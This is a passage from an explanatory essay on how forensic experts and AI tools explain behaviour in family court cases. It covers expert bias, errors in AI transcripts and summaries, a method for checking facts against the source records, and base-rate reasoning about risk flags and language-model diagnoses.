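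There is much less research on family cases. In 2017 Guarnera, Murrie and Boccaccini wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about agreement in most other forensic evaluations, particularly civil ones. They also listed child protection among the areas that lack standardised tools. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Why Do Forensic Experts Disagree?* quotes both passages. Studies of how far clinicians agree on case formulations have had mixed results. But if three assessors wrote independent reports on why Mr K missed his visits, we would have no good basis for estimating how likely all three were to give the same reason.

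### Drifting towards the side that pays

Prosecution and defence experts may disagree because being hired by one side affects their judgement, or because each lawyer picked someone who already held a convenient view. To separate these explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned experts to a side themselves. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used to assess sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large number of files.

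The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that 108 experts returned some weeks later, met a real attorney and scored the same four files using two standard instruments for measuring risk. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was a d of 0.85, which means that the average expert on the prosecution side would score an offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the defence side.

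Not every expert showed the effect. It was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which leaves more to the rater's judgement, than on a scale that mostly counts facts about the offender's history. A causal account leaves even more to judgement than the checklist, so the effect could well be stronger there, although the experiment didn't test this.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in credibility assessment, many of them students, to review a summary of a child sexual abuse case for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyers or for the court. The side made no significant difference to how credible the participants rated the child's statement, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence that undermined it. Half the participants used a structured method for comparing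 hypotheses, which made no significant difference. The sample was smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a modest effect. An expert's causal account consists largely of selected evidence, so it can be slanted even when the final rating isn't.

Payment is only one source of bias. Hudon reports on a 2025 scoping review, a survey of the available research, that identified 10 cognitive biases in 24 studies of forensic psychiatry. The reviewers most often discussed gender bias, allegiance to the hiring side and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. They thought structured methods more promising than self-awareness, although Otzipka and Volbert's result suggests that structure doesn't always help. *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* (Lieslehto, Tiihonen and colleagues,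 2026) cites a survey across 39 countries in which 79% of forensic mental health professionals were concerned about bias in forensic evaluations. Many clinicians try to correct for their biases through introspection, which Guarnera, Murrie and Boccaccini say is ineffective and may make things worse.

A social worker who assesses Mr K for a local authority already works for one of the parties. Murrie and colleagues tested only psychologists and psychiatrists, so the size of any similar effect among social workers is unknown.

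### The missing answer key

Nearly all research on the accuracy of human experts concerns classification and prediction, because these can be checked in some way. Researchers can find out whether a prisoner reoffended, for example. They can't observe what a man who worked night shifts would have done without them, so they usually have no known causes to compare with the experts' explanations. The accuracy of those explanations is therefore largely unmeasured, and there is not yet a figure to support a claim that a model explains behaviour as accurately as an expert.

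Researchers who use the experts' own conclusions as the answer key are measuring agreement with the experts, rather than whether the experts were right. Lieslehto and colleagues used 253 reports from Finland's largest forensic psychiatric hospital to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell whether the examiners had found the person criminally responsible. Using the psychiatric section alone, it would correctly rank a pair of reports, one from each group, about 90% of the time. Using the legal documents, including the description of the crime, it did no better than chance.

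The classifier learned to predict the examiners' conclusions, so if they were wrong about a defendant, a prediction that repeated their error would count as correct. The same team also wrote both the psychiatric section and the conclusion, and may have worded the section to prepare for the conclusion. The result for the legal documents may still mean that examiners rely more on the diagnosis than on how the illness connects with the particular act, though a simple classifier could also have missed that connection in the text.

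### Do rules that beat experts show that a language model will?

It is tempting to reason from Meehl's research to language models. Software has matched or beaten experts in most comparisons for seventy years, and a language model is software, so it should do the same. Grove and Meehl's definition of the mechanical method might even seem to include a language model, which also produces its output by calculation. But the studies they reviewed tested equations and scoring tables, which differ from a language model in ways that matter:

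| | Statistical rule | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a fact the same weight in every case | Yes | No | Not reliably |
| Has weights fitted to known outcomes | Yes | Only through occasional feedback | Not for causes of behaviour |
| Has an error rate measured on new cases | Usually | Rarely | For some tasks, not for causal accounts |
| Can use a fact that nobody planned for | No | Yes | Yes |

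None of a language model's internal numbers is the weight for a night shift, although those numbers stay fixed while people use the model. How much the shifts count in a draft about Mr K can depend on how the assessor words the question, what else is in the file and which tokens the software happens to pick. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version between the draft and the hearing.

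Developers train modern models partly by rewarding them for solving mathematical problems and writing programs that a computer can check, which is one reason models have become so good at both. No such check exists for an explanation of why a father missed a visit, so the model depends on what people have written about similar fathers and on which explanations raters preferred. Clinicians with the weaknesses described above wrote much of that text.

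The argument has some merit, because consistency alone is worth a lot. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas, such as one that weights every factor equally, often beat experts, as long as someone chooses the right factors and knows whether each raises or lowers the odds. An assessor could gain some of this advantage by asking a model the same questions about every file and putting its answers into a fixed formula. That would be a statistical rule with the model supplying the inputs, and someone would still have to test it against outcomes.

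Even a well-tested formula would not explain Mr K's behaviour. Suppose a contact centre used records on 5,000 fathers to fit a formula that predicts attendance from travel time, working hours and past visits. It might forecast his next visit better than any psychologist. But it would be equally accurate whether fathers missed visits because of their shifts or chose those shifts because they dreaded the visits.

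Meehl himself saw a limit to rules. He imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular night. If the professor has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. The cancelled visits in Mr K's file are a fact of this kind. Clinicians can notice them, and so can a language model, because it reads ordinary text. However, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who could overrule a formula did so too often and were less accurate than the formula.

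### Two imperfect judges

A better argument for models, which doesn't depend on Meehl, is that the human standard is low. Experts often disagree, gain little from experience and drift towards whoever hired them, so an imperfect tool may still do better. Hudon argues for comparing "2 imperfect systems of reasoning" rather than comparing AI with an ideal evaluator. A model has no fee at stake, and an assessor can run it twenty times on Mr K's file in an afternoon. Researchers could also test it on thousands of old cases, more than any human expert would agree to review. In a 2024 study that Hudon cites, GPT-4 scored at about the 75th percentile of physicians on psychiatry exam questions, and current models are much stronger.

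This could turn out to be right, particularly for tasks with an answer key. But Hudon notes that those early comparisons set models mainly against trainees and early-career clinicians, and none tested them against board-certified forensic psychiatrists on psycholegal assessments. Algorithms also don't always outperform people. Hudon cites an influential 2018 study which argued that COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise. A model can also favour the hiring side, because its answers can depend on how the user frames the question.

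The comparison also leaves out that human experts make different mistakes from one another, so several of them can correct an error. If three experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a case and err independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If all three have relied on the same model and repeat its errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement makes the opinion look stronger than it is. Real experts share training and often read each other's reports, as those in *Re Y* may have done, so their errors aren't independent either and the true gain is smaller than eight points. If the local authority's social worker, the father's expert and the children's guardian all gave Mr K's file to the same model, the court could receive three reports with the same explanation, avoidant attachment, and have little more evidence than one report would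 provide.

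## Checking the facts the explanation rests on

Suppose all three reports on Mr K draw on the same summary of his file, and the summary doesn't mention that the contact centre cancelled two of the seven visits recorded as missed. All three experts will then try to explain seven absences when there were only five, and their reports can mislead the court even if their reasoning is sound.

Facts usually pass through several stages before they reach a report. Someone talks to the assessor, software turns a recording of the conversation into text, and a language model condenses the text into a note. Months later, a model or a person condenses many such notes into a summary or a chronology (a dated list of events). At any stage, a relevant fact can drop out (an omission), or a statement the source doesn't support can get in (a confabulation, which most medical studies call a hallucination). Later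 documents repeat the error, so a reader who finds the same statement in four places may think four people confirmed it.

### From the conversation to the transcript

Some information never reaches the transcription software. As *Beyond human ears* points out, AI scribes that work from audio can't capture body language or visible distress. If Mr K looks at the floor when the assessor mentions his daughter, the transcript will contain a pause at most. It will also lack anything he says after the assessor switches off the recorder. A checker can suspect that such information is missing when a note contains only speech and nothing about how the person looked or behaved. The assessor can fill this gap by writing down her own observations on the same day.

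Transcription software can be less accurate for people with some accents or speech impediments and for people whose first language isn't English, according to research cited by Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute. He was presenting the institute's study of social workers' tools at a webinar in February 2026, and CELCIS published the transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

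Gaps or gibberish in a transcript at least show the reader that the recording was unclear. Newer tools often hide this because, according to the legal charity JUSTICE, they use a language model to fill in what is missing when the sound is poor or there are long silences. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports that JUSTICE's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, argues this builds in "a hallucination risk as a design choice". The resulting text is more likely to be plausible but also more likely to be made up. For example, a pause by Mr K could be transcribed as a sentence he never spoke.

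Lefley bases her warning on how the tools work and on the Ada Lovelace Institute's 39 interviews, and she doesn't give an error rate. The most serious error found in the interviews was an AI summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. Social Work Today quotes the social worker as saying that "at no point did the client actually, you know, talk about suicidal ideation". The social worker caught the error before it reached the council's records. Other notes contained the wrong people's names. Bruff gave another example, in which a document covered the weather or someone's pets when the social worker wanted it to record that the parents' intense arguments were distressing their child.

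Nobody knows how common such errors are. Bruff explained that councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save. None of the social workers he described thought that errors had got through in their own records, but some worried about their colleagues'. Most of them liked the tools, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Even a low error rate would matter because the tools are widely used. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice* that 85 local authorities used one of these tools in 2025. According to a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), court documents in family cases frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because of social workers' transcription tools.

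### When the recording no longer exists

Playing the recording is the obvious way to check a disputed sentence, but Lefley says that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. According to a leaflet for families from Beam, which makes one of the tools, the social worker's organisation sets the period, normally 30 to 60 days and sometimes longer. English law limits care proceedings to 26 weeks, and many cases take longer, so the audio of an early interview will often be gone by the final hearing.

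The social worker may not be able to fill the gap from memory. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) notes that someone giving evidence months later might not recognise the AI version of a meeting, especially if she didn't review it at the time.

Lefley gives the example of a local authority that relies on a parent's suicidal thoughts to meet the legal threshold for a care order. If the parent replies "I didn't say that", the court has no authoritative record to settle the matter. A parent who did say it can also falsely deny it, knowing that no recording exists. Lefley calls this the liar's dividend.

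Before these tools arrived, social workers rarely recorded interviews and courts managed with handwritten notes. But a social worker who wrote her own note could testify that she had heard the words and chosen to write them down. With an AI note, she may only be able to say that she noticed no errors. The AI note also looks like a neutral record, which may give it more weight than a handwritten one.

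In criminal cases, according to Lefley, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service have a joint procedure that stresses keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it. The Law Society has asked for the same safeguard in AI court transcription, Today's Family Lawyer reports. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree standards for family cases, which would have to balance keeping the audio against privacy and storage limits. Until then, an assessor should ask for the audio on the day she is instructed, and listen to the passages her explanation depends on before the deletion date. Sometimes the parent also has a recording. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* describes a warning from family justice leaders that more parents now secretly record social workers, some because they don't trust them.

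### How often summaries leave things out

Researchers have measured errors in AI summaries mainly in hospitals and clinics. In the most recent study, François Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford built a tool that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise hospital stays. According to Epocrates, 11 hospital doctors received drafts by email overnight during a ten-week pilot and could use, edit or ignore them. Hudon reports the error rates for 100 of the summaries.

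*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied a scribe that drafts notes from recorded consultations. In the summer of 2024, doctors trying out the scribe at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 notes it had drafted from their own consultations, usually on the same day.

Two comparisons used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and are now mostly of historical interest. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 doctors reviewed two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a doctor and one by GPT-4 Turbo, without knowing which was which. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

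| Text | Written by | Confabulations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries, Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro | in 2% | in 25% |
| Clinic notes, Davis | AI scribe (2024) | in 11.5% | in 18% |
| Discharge summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23 per summary | 1.75 per summary |
| Discharge summaries | Doctors | 0.31 per summary | 0.86 per summary |
| Emergency summaries | GPT-4 | in 42% | in 47% |
| Emergency summaries | GPT-3.5 | in 64% | in 50% |

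The studies used different records and reviewers, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but confabulations seem to have fallen much faster than omissions. Doctors also make both kinds of error, and they confabulated slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo did.

An error rate also depends on what the researchers counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, also from the GPT-4 era, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% were confabulated. This figure can't be compared directly with the 42% figure, which counts summaries. If errors at the 1.47% rate fell at random, about half of all 50-sentence summaries would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^50 ≈ 0.52). An assessor given a supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" should ask whether the supplier counted sentences or whole documents.

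Grolleau and colleagues concluded that tools like theirs carry minimal safety risk, which is reasonable for a hospital. Only one of the 100 summaries could have caused even moderate harm, and the doctors who received them were treating the patients. An assessor often first learns about the person from the file and may rely on many summaries at once. If she uses ten, and each independently has a 25% chance of leaving out something relevant, the chance that at least one does is 94% (1 − 0.75^10). If each independently has a 2% chance of containing a confabulation, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

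Taylor and colleagues also asked the doctors how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%), at least one error carried a risk of serious harm. One note wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. Omissions were more common, but a confabulation was about twice as likely to be serious (9 of 41, against 7 of 64). The true omission rate may be higher than 18%, because the doctors compared the notes with their memories, not the recordings, and would have missed anything they had forgotten.

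About 9% of those notes contained a third kind of error, in which the software put something that someone had really said in the wrong place. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In a family case, the same slip could attribute the mother's drinking to the father. A search for the word "drinking" would find it in the transcript, so the checker has to confirm who was speaking as well. (A model can also keep a fact and give it the wrong meaning, as happened in the Victorian child-protection case.)

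Omissions don't always outnumber confabulations. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), the model's summaries were at least as complete as the doctors' but contained more confabulations. Length may partly explain the difference. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a larger model wrote longer notes and left out less. Its longer notes tended to contain more wrong additions, though these remained a small share of all errors. An assessor can therefore probably reduce omissions by using a newer model and asking for a longer summary, but will then have more text to check.

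These are all studies of medical notes, and a child-protection file is harder to summarise. It may cover twenty years and contain contradictory accounts, and the assessor's copy often has passages blacked out. In the emergency department study, reviewers found 15 cases in which GPT-4 had filled in redacted text, once with "headache". Current models are probably much better at handling redactions, but an assessor should still check every sentence that comes from a redacted page.

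### Why a missing fact is harder to find than an invented one

A checker can catch confabulations by looking up the source of each sentence in the summary, so a summary of 60 sentences needs 60 lookups. This method doesn't find omissions, because there is no sentence to look up. To be sure that nothing relevant is missing, the checker would have to read the whole file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

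Hudon argues that omission is probably the most dangerous error in forensic work, because a report can still be fluent and seem balanced without the one fact that contradicts it. Davis's severity ratings seem to conflict with this. I think the difference comes from how people use the documents. In a clinic, an invented diagnosis or drug dose can quickly do harm because a doctor may act on it at once. A causal account depends on comparing explanations, and a single contrary fact can change which is more likely. If a summary leaves out one of five examples of Mr K keeping his distance from people, the attachment explanation hardly changes, but leaving out his night shifts removes its main rival.

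Omissions matter more if they remove contrary facts more often than supporting ones, and there are some signs that they do. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 16% of the staff who answered a survey had noticed that the tool's notes were biased towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. One doctor said that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". This is only what staff noticed, but an assessor should expect something similar. Childhood neglect, depression and anger at professionals often appear together in case reports, and a work rota usually doesn't appear with them, so a model may well keep the first three and leave out the rota.

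Bias can also affect how a summary describes someone. Social Work Today reports a study in which some models, given long-term care records from an English local authority, played down women's health needs compared with men's. Summaries about men were much more likely to include words such as "disabled" and "complex". Parker notes that a social worker may find this bias harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy. Each summary can look accurate by itself, so the checker needs two to compare. One simple test is to change "father" to "mother" throughout a copy of the file, run the summary again and see what was added or left out.

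### What the summary does to Mr K's absences

Suppose the contact centre's attendance sheet records each visit only as "attended" or "did not attend". The cancellations are in two emails from the centre, and the night shifts are in a rota from Mr K's employer. The model's "7 of 12 visits" matches the sheet, so someone who checks only the sheet won't notice the error.

The correct figure is 5 of 10, or 50%, which is eight percentage points lower. The missing emails also contain evidence about causes. The centre caused two of the seven "absences", so nothing in Mr K's childhood could explain them. The emails might also help to explain a later absence. If he had swapped a shift to be free for a visit that the centre then cancelled, he may have been less willing to swap shifts for the next one. An assessor who hasn't seen the emails won't know to ask him about this.

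A model can introduce further errors when it merges many documents into a chronology. One angry exchange with a social worker may appear in her case note, a later referral and a court statement, and be listed as three incidents. An early suspicion can also turn into a conclusion. In the emergency department study, two of GPT-4's summaries gave an interim plan as the final one. A checker can spot both problems if every row has the date of the event, the date of the document and the name of the person who first reported the event. Three rows with the same event date and the same first reporter probably describe one event.

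### Tracing facts to the source, then searching for what is missing

Most people check a summary by looking up its sentences in the file. This catches confabulations, but an assessor also has to work in the other direction, from the file to the summary:

1. Write the explanation in one sentence and list the facts it needs. For Mr K, these include the number of visits he missed, the neglect in his childhood and some evidence that he avoids closeness.
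2. Find each fact in the earliest document that contains it and read the whole entry. Note who reported it and whether that person saw it happen.
3. Recount every number from the original records.
4. Before going back to the file, list what would weaken the explanation. For Mr K, this could be a visit that never took place, a practical reason for an absence, or a sign of warmth towards his daughter.
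5. Search the file for each item on that list, and read everything dated within a few days of each absence.
6. Ask the person. Go through the dates with Mr K and ask what happened on each one.
7. State in the report which sources were unavailable, such as a deleted recording.

The fourth step comes before the search to guard against confirmation bias. With a written list, the assessor has to look for specific things she might otherwise overlook.

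Reading a random sample of pages is a poor substitute. If Mr K's file has 400 pages and the two emails take up one page each, an assessor who reads 30 pages at random has only a 14% chance of seeing at least one of them. A search for "cancel" would probably find both in seconds. But it could miss an email that says "the centre will be closed on Saturday", so the fifth step also includes reading around the dates.

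A language model can help with the search. The assessor can ask it for every passage that gives a reason for a missed visit, with the exact words and page number, and then open each page to check. This task suits a model because it can read all 400 pages and a person can quickly check each result. But if the model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that nothing is there, since the search can miss passages just as the summary did. Asking again in different words or using a different model helps.

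After these checks, the first line of the draft about Mr K would read: "Mr K missed 5 of the 10 visits the centre offered, and 4 of those 5 followed a night shift."

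## Weighing the signs against base rates

The corrected count doesn't settle whether Mr K has an avoidant attachment style, and if he doesn't, the draft's explanation fails. Causal explanations usually depend on a classification like this. A report may attribute a fire to the defendant's schizophrenia, or a child's injury to a parent's "high risk" rating. Assessors and models infer these classifications from signs, but how much a sign proves depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among similar people, which has to come from outside the file.

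### The flag and the 1,000 families

Suppose that schools, doctors and neighbours refer 1,000 families to a local authority, and that a child will come to serious harm in 50 of them. The authority flags some families as high risk, using a checklist, a formula or a language model's rating. The flag picks out 80% of the families where harm will follow, a share known as its sensitivity. It also wrongly picks out 20% of the rest, which is its false positive rate. (These figures are invented.)

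| | Harm follows | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Serious harm follows in only 40 of the 230 flagged families, so the flag's positive predictive value, the share of flagged families in which serious harm follows, is 17%. The flag correctly classifies 80% of families with serious harm and 80% of those without it, but there are 950 families without serious harm and only 50 with it. It therefore wrongly flags 190 families and correctly flags 40.

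Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer without a table:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (how often the sign appears with the condition / how often it appears without it)

The odds of harm before the flag are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The flag appears in 80% of families where harm will follow and 20% of other families, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17%.

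The flag raises the probability of harm from 5% to 17%, while the probability among unflagged families falls to 1.3%. A manager could sensibly use the flag to decide whom to visit first. But with a likelihood ratio of 4, a flag makes harm more likely than not only if the base rate is above 20%.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The flag fails this requirement. Predicting "no serious harm" for every family would be right 950 times out of 1,000, while following the flag would be right 800 times. The rarer the condition, the harder it is for a fairly accurate sign to do better than the base rate.

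Predicting "no harm" for everyone misses all 50 children. Missing a child is worse than making an unnecessary visit, so the number of correct decisions can't be the only measure. *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis* (2026) proposes that, in forensic psychiatry, people should account for the local base rate and weight the harm done by each kind of mistake before relying on an inference that a model helped to make. The paper offers only illustrative demonstrations, but the principle is sound. For example, 190 false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a home visit, but not if it leads to a child's removal.

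Meehl and Rosen also complained that base rates were "virtually never reported" in the research on psychological tests. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse the probability of the sign given the condition with the probability of the condition given the sign. In the family example, the first is 80% and the second is 17%. A report makes this mistake if it argues that fathers with avoidant attachment often miss visits, that Mr K missed visits, and that he therefore probably has avoidant attachment. The report also needs to state how often fathers without avoidant attachment miss visits.

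### Why a good test score may not carry over

Researchers often test a method on a set in which half the cases are positive, because this gives them enough of each kind to study. If the authority tested its flag on 500 families where harm followed and 500 where it didn't, the flag would pick out 400 of the first group and 100 of the second. Its positive predictive value would be 80%, although nothing about the flag had changed:

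| Base rate | Positive predictive value of the same flag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

Base rates have the same effect in real research. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Algorithms in two of the studies had the same likelihood ratio, 6.2. The positive predictive value was 84% in a Turkish sample of 218 people, 45% of whom had attempted suicide, but 4% among 530,639 American patients, 0.7% of whom went on to harm themselves.

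Spittal and colleagues then calculated how an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10 would do in different populations. A flag for suicide risk would be correct 0.1% of the time in the general population and 17% of the time among people recently discharged after self-harm. In the discharged group, a flag for repeated self-harm would be correct 66% of the time. They concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. The algorithms were mostly conventional statistical programs, but the same arithmetic applies to a language model's rating.

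Many tests of language models use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis, of which 13 used vignettes and only 2 followed patients forward in time. A vignette's author usually knows the answer and chooses facts that point to it, whereas a real file has gaps and a lot of irrelevant information. A model's sensitivity and false positive rate may therefore both be worse in practice than in these tests, in addition to the base rate problem.

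*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* found that models' diagnoses had a higher positive predictive value when the models reasoned at length or checked their own answers. The cases came from a handbook that accompanies the American diagnostic manual, so each had a diagnosis. An assessor can reasonably adopt both techniques, but can't expect the same predictive value among people who may have no disorder.

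### How well models diagnose

Newer models do very well on written cases. In a 2026 study, Fong, Carollo and Dal Maso gave two OpenAI models 46 psychiatric cases with known diagnoses, and two clinical psychologists rated how close the models' answers came. GPT-3.5's accuracy varied with the wording of the request. GPT-5.1 was highly accurate whatever the wording, and whether the case was written as a story or an outline. The researchers caution that agreeing with a reference diagnosis on prepared cases isn't equivalent to full diagnostic practice.

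Models have more difficulty with real clinical records. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) tested them on such records and found that they were fairly accurate at identifying broad categories, such as mood disorders, but much less accurate at naming the specific disorder, which an explanation of behaviour often requires.

Models can also overuse particular labels. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared models with mental health professionals on first-person accounts by people with and without personality disorders. Several of the best models scored above the professionals' average. But avoidant personality disorder, a lasting pattern of avoiding people for fear of rejection, made up 15% of all diagnoses, mostly because of the models. None of the people had it, so the label's positive predictive value in that group was zero. Avoidant attachment is a different concept and isn't a disorder, but a reader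 of the draft about Mr K has reason to ask whether the model would call almost any father who stays away "avoidant".

Before making a diagnosis, a psychiatrist records which symptoms are present. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, compared ten models with 108 clinicians on this step. An actor played three patients, one each with depression, mania and schizophrenia. The clinicians watched videos of the interviews, while the models received only the transcripts. Both groups rated 100 symptoms per interview as present, absent or impossible to assess, and the researchers scored the ratings against those of three expert trainers.

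The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, got 72% of the ratings right, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians, most of whom were early in their careers. GPT-5.1's lead over the clinicians was not statistically significant in any of the three interviews. The clinicians did better as a group. The most common clinician rating for each symptom was wrong 69 times out of 300, while the majority vote from three runs of GPT-5.1 was wrong 84 times.

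GPT-5.1 and the clinicians also made different errors. The clinicians tended to judge a symptom present or absent when the experts thought there was too little information to tell. GPT-5.1 more often answered "not assessable" for symptoms the experts considered absent, especially symptoms that a rater has to see, such as restlessness. This caution is useful in a court report, where an assessor has to state what the evidence can't establish. But according to the Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, the figures apply only to individual symptoms, not to diagnoses. All three "patients" were also ill, so the study can't show how often a model would find an illness in a healthy person.

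### How well models rate risk

The evidence on rating suicide risk is weaker and mostly concerns older models. Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction*, gave GPT-4 and six senior clinicians short statements that patients had written when joining an online mental health service. They had to predict which patients would report suicidal thoughts with a plan. In one comparison, 140 patients had done so on joining and 200 never reported suicidal thoughts:

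| | Patients with a plan correctly flagged | Other patients wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value in the study | The same if 5% of patients had a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (average) | 53% | 18% | 69% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 29% | 60% | 10% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the study's error rates. The 5% is an assumption, but the proportion of such patients in a service would probably be far lower than the study's 41%.

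Lee and colleagues then added one sentence to each statement, either "I have attempted suicide before" or "I have never attempted suicide before". A past attempt is a strong sign, since 39% of the patients with a plan had made one, compared with 7% of the others. The clinicians became more accurate. GPT-4 flagged more of the patients with a plan (84%), but it also wrongly flagged 49% of the others, up from 29%. That is about 40 more false alarms among 200 patients, only 14 of whom had ever attempted suicide, so at least 26 of the extra false alarms must involve patients whose statements included the denial. The word "suicide" alone may have been enough, although the study didn't test this. Newer models are probably much better at this, but an assessor could easily check by adding a denial to a copy of the file.

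A model can also give consistent ratings that are not very accurate. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared Mixtral, a small model from 2023, with four experts who rated 100 conversations from a crisis text line for young people. With the randomness turned off, the model gave identical ratings every time for the high-risk categories. In its best set-up, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on positive and negative cases) was between 0.54 and 0.71, compared with 0.50 for guessing. It did poorly on some of the most clinically important items.

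*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on vignettes built from the experiences of 180 people who had been through suicidal feelings or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. The models usually identified the risk, and their severity ratings agreed substantially with those of the people themselves. But everyone in the sample had experienced the problem they described, so the study couldn't measure false alarms properly, and a system that always answered "at risk" would also have done well.

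### Do models take the base rate into account?

People often neglect base rates, and experts do too. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, many surgeons gave answers that neglected the base rate to some degree. In one scenario, with figures close to those of the 1,000 families, the chance of a broken wrist bone was 5%, and a positive scan raised it only to about 15%.

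Early language models seemed to neglect base rates, as people do. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 did so about as often as people. It also cites evidence that both do better with natural frequencies, which are counts such as "50 of 1,000 families", than with percentages.

Current models usually get the calculation right. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models problems that stated the base rate, the hit rate and the false positive rate. If a condition affects 1% of people, and a test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, a person who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having the condition. GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost perfect on such problems.

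Jhang then put similar numbers into short stories and gave them to smaller models. In a pilot with only a few problems, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30. Asking GPT-4o mini for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its error to 19 points, but telling it to work from the starting probability to the final one lowered it to about 6. Jhang did not test the leading models on the stories, so their near-perfect scores apply only to clearly stated problems. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models scored near the maximum overall, but their errors clustered in questions that needed Bayesian reasoning. Models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so a second model may not catch the first one's mistake.

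A model can also give a base rate too much weight. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of texts was AI-written, then asked them to judge whether particular texts were. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models gave this share too little weight. Afterwards, five of the six model families gave it too much, by an amount that depended on the model and the wording. The researchers use the Bayesian answer as a reference point and don't assume that every sensible judge must match it.

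All these experiments supplied the base rate, but Mr K's file doesn't. Unless the assessor provides one, the model's draft will depend on the associations it has learned. The probabilities that a model assigns to words can't replace a base rate. The full title of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* includes the statement that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Word probabilities reflect what people write about, and textbooks and case reports rarely describe neglected children who grew up to attend every appointment.

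Models may also object on moral grounds when someone else's reasoning uses base rates for groups of people. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They combined the evidence about as well as people did. But when they read about a person who had reasoned the same way, they rated that person as less competent and less moral, and did so more strongly than human participants had. An assessor who asks a model to review a report that uses base rates by sex could therefore get a moral objection to correct arithmetic.

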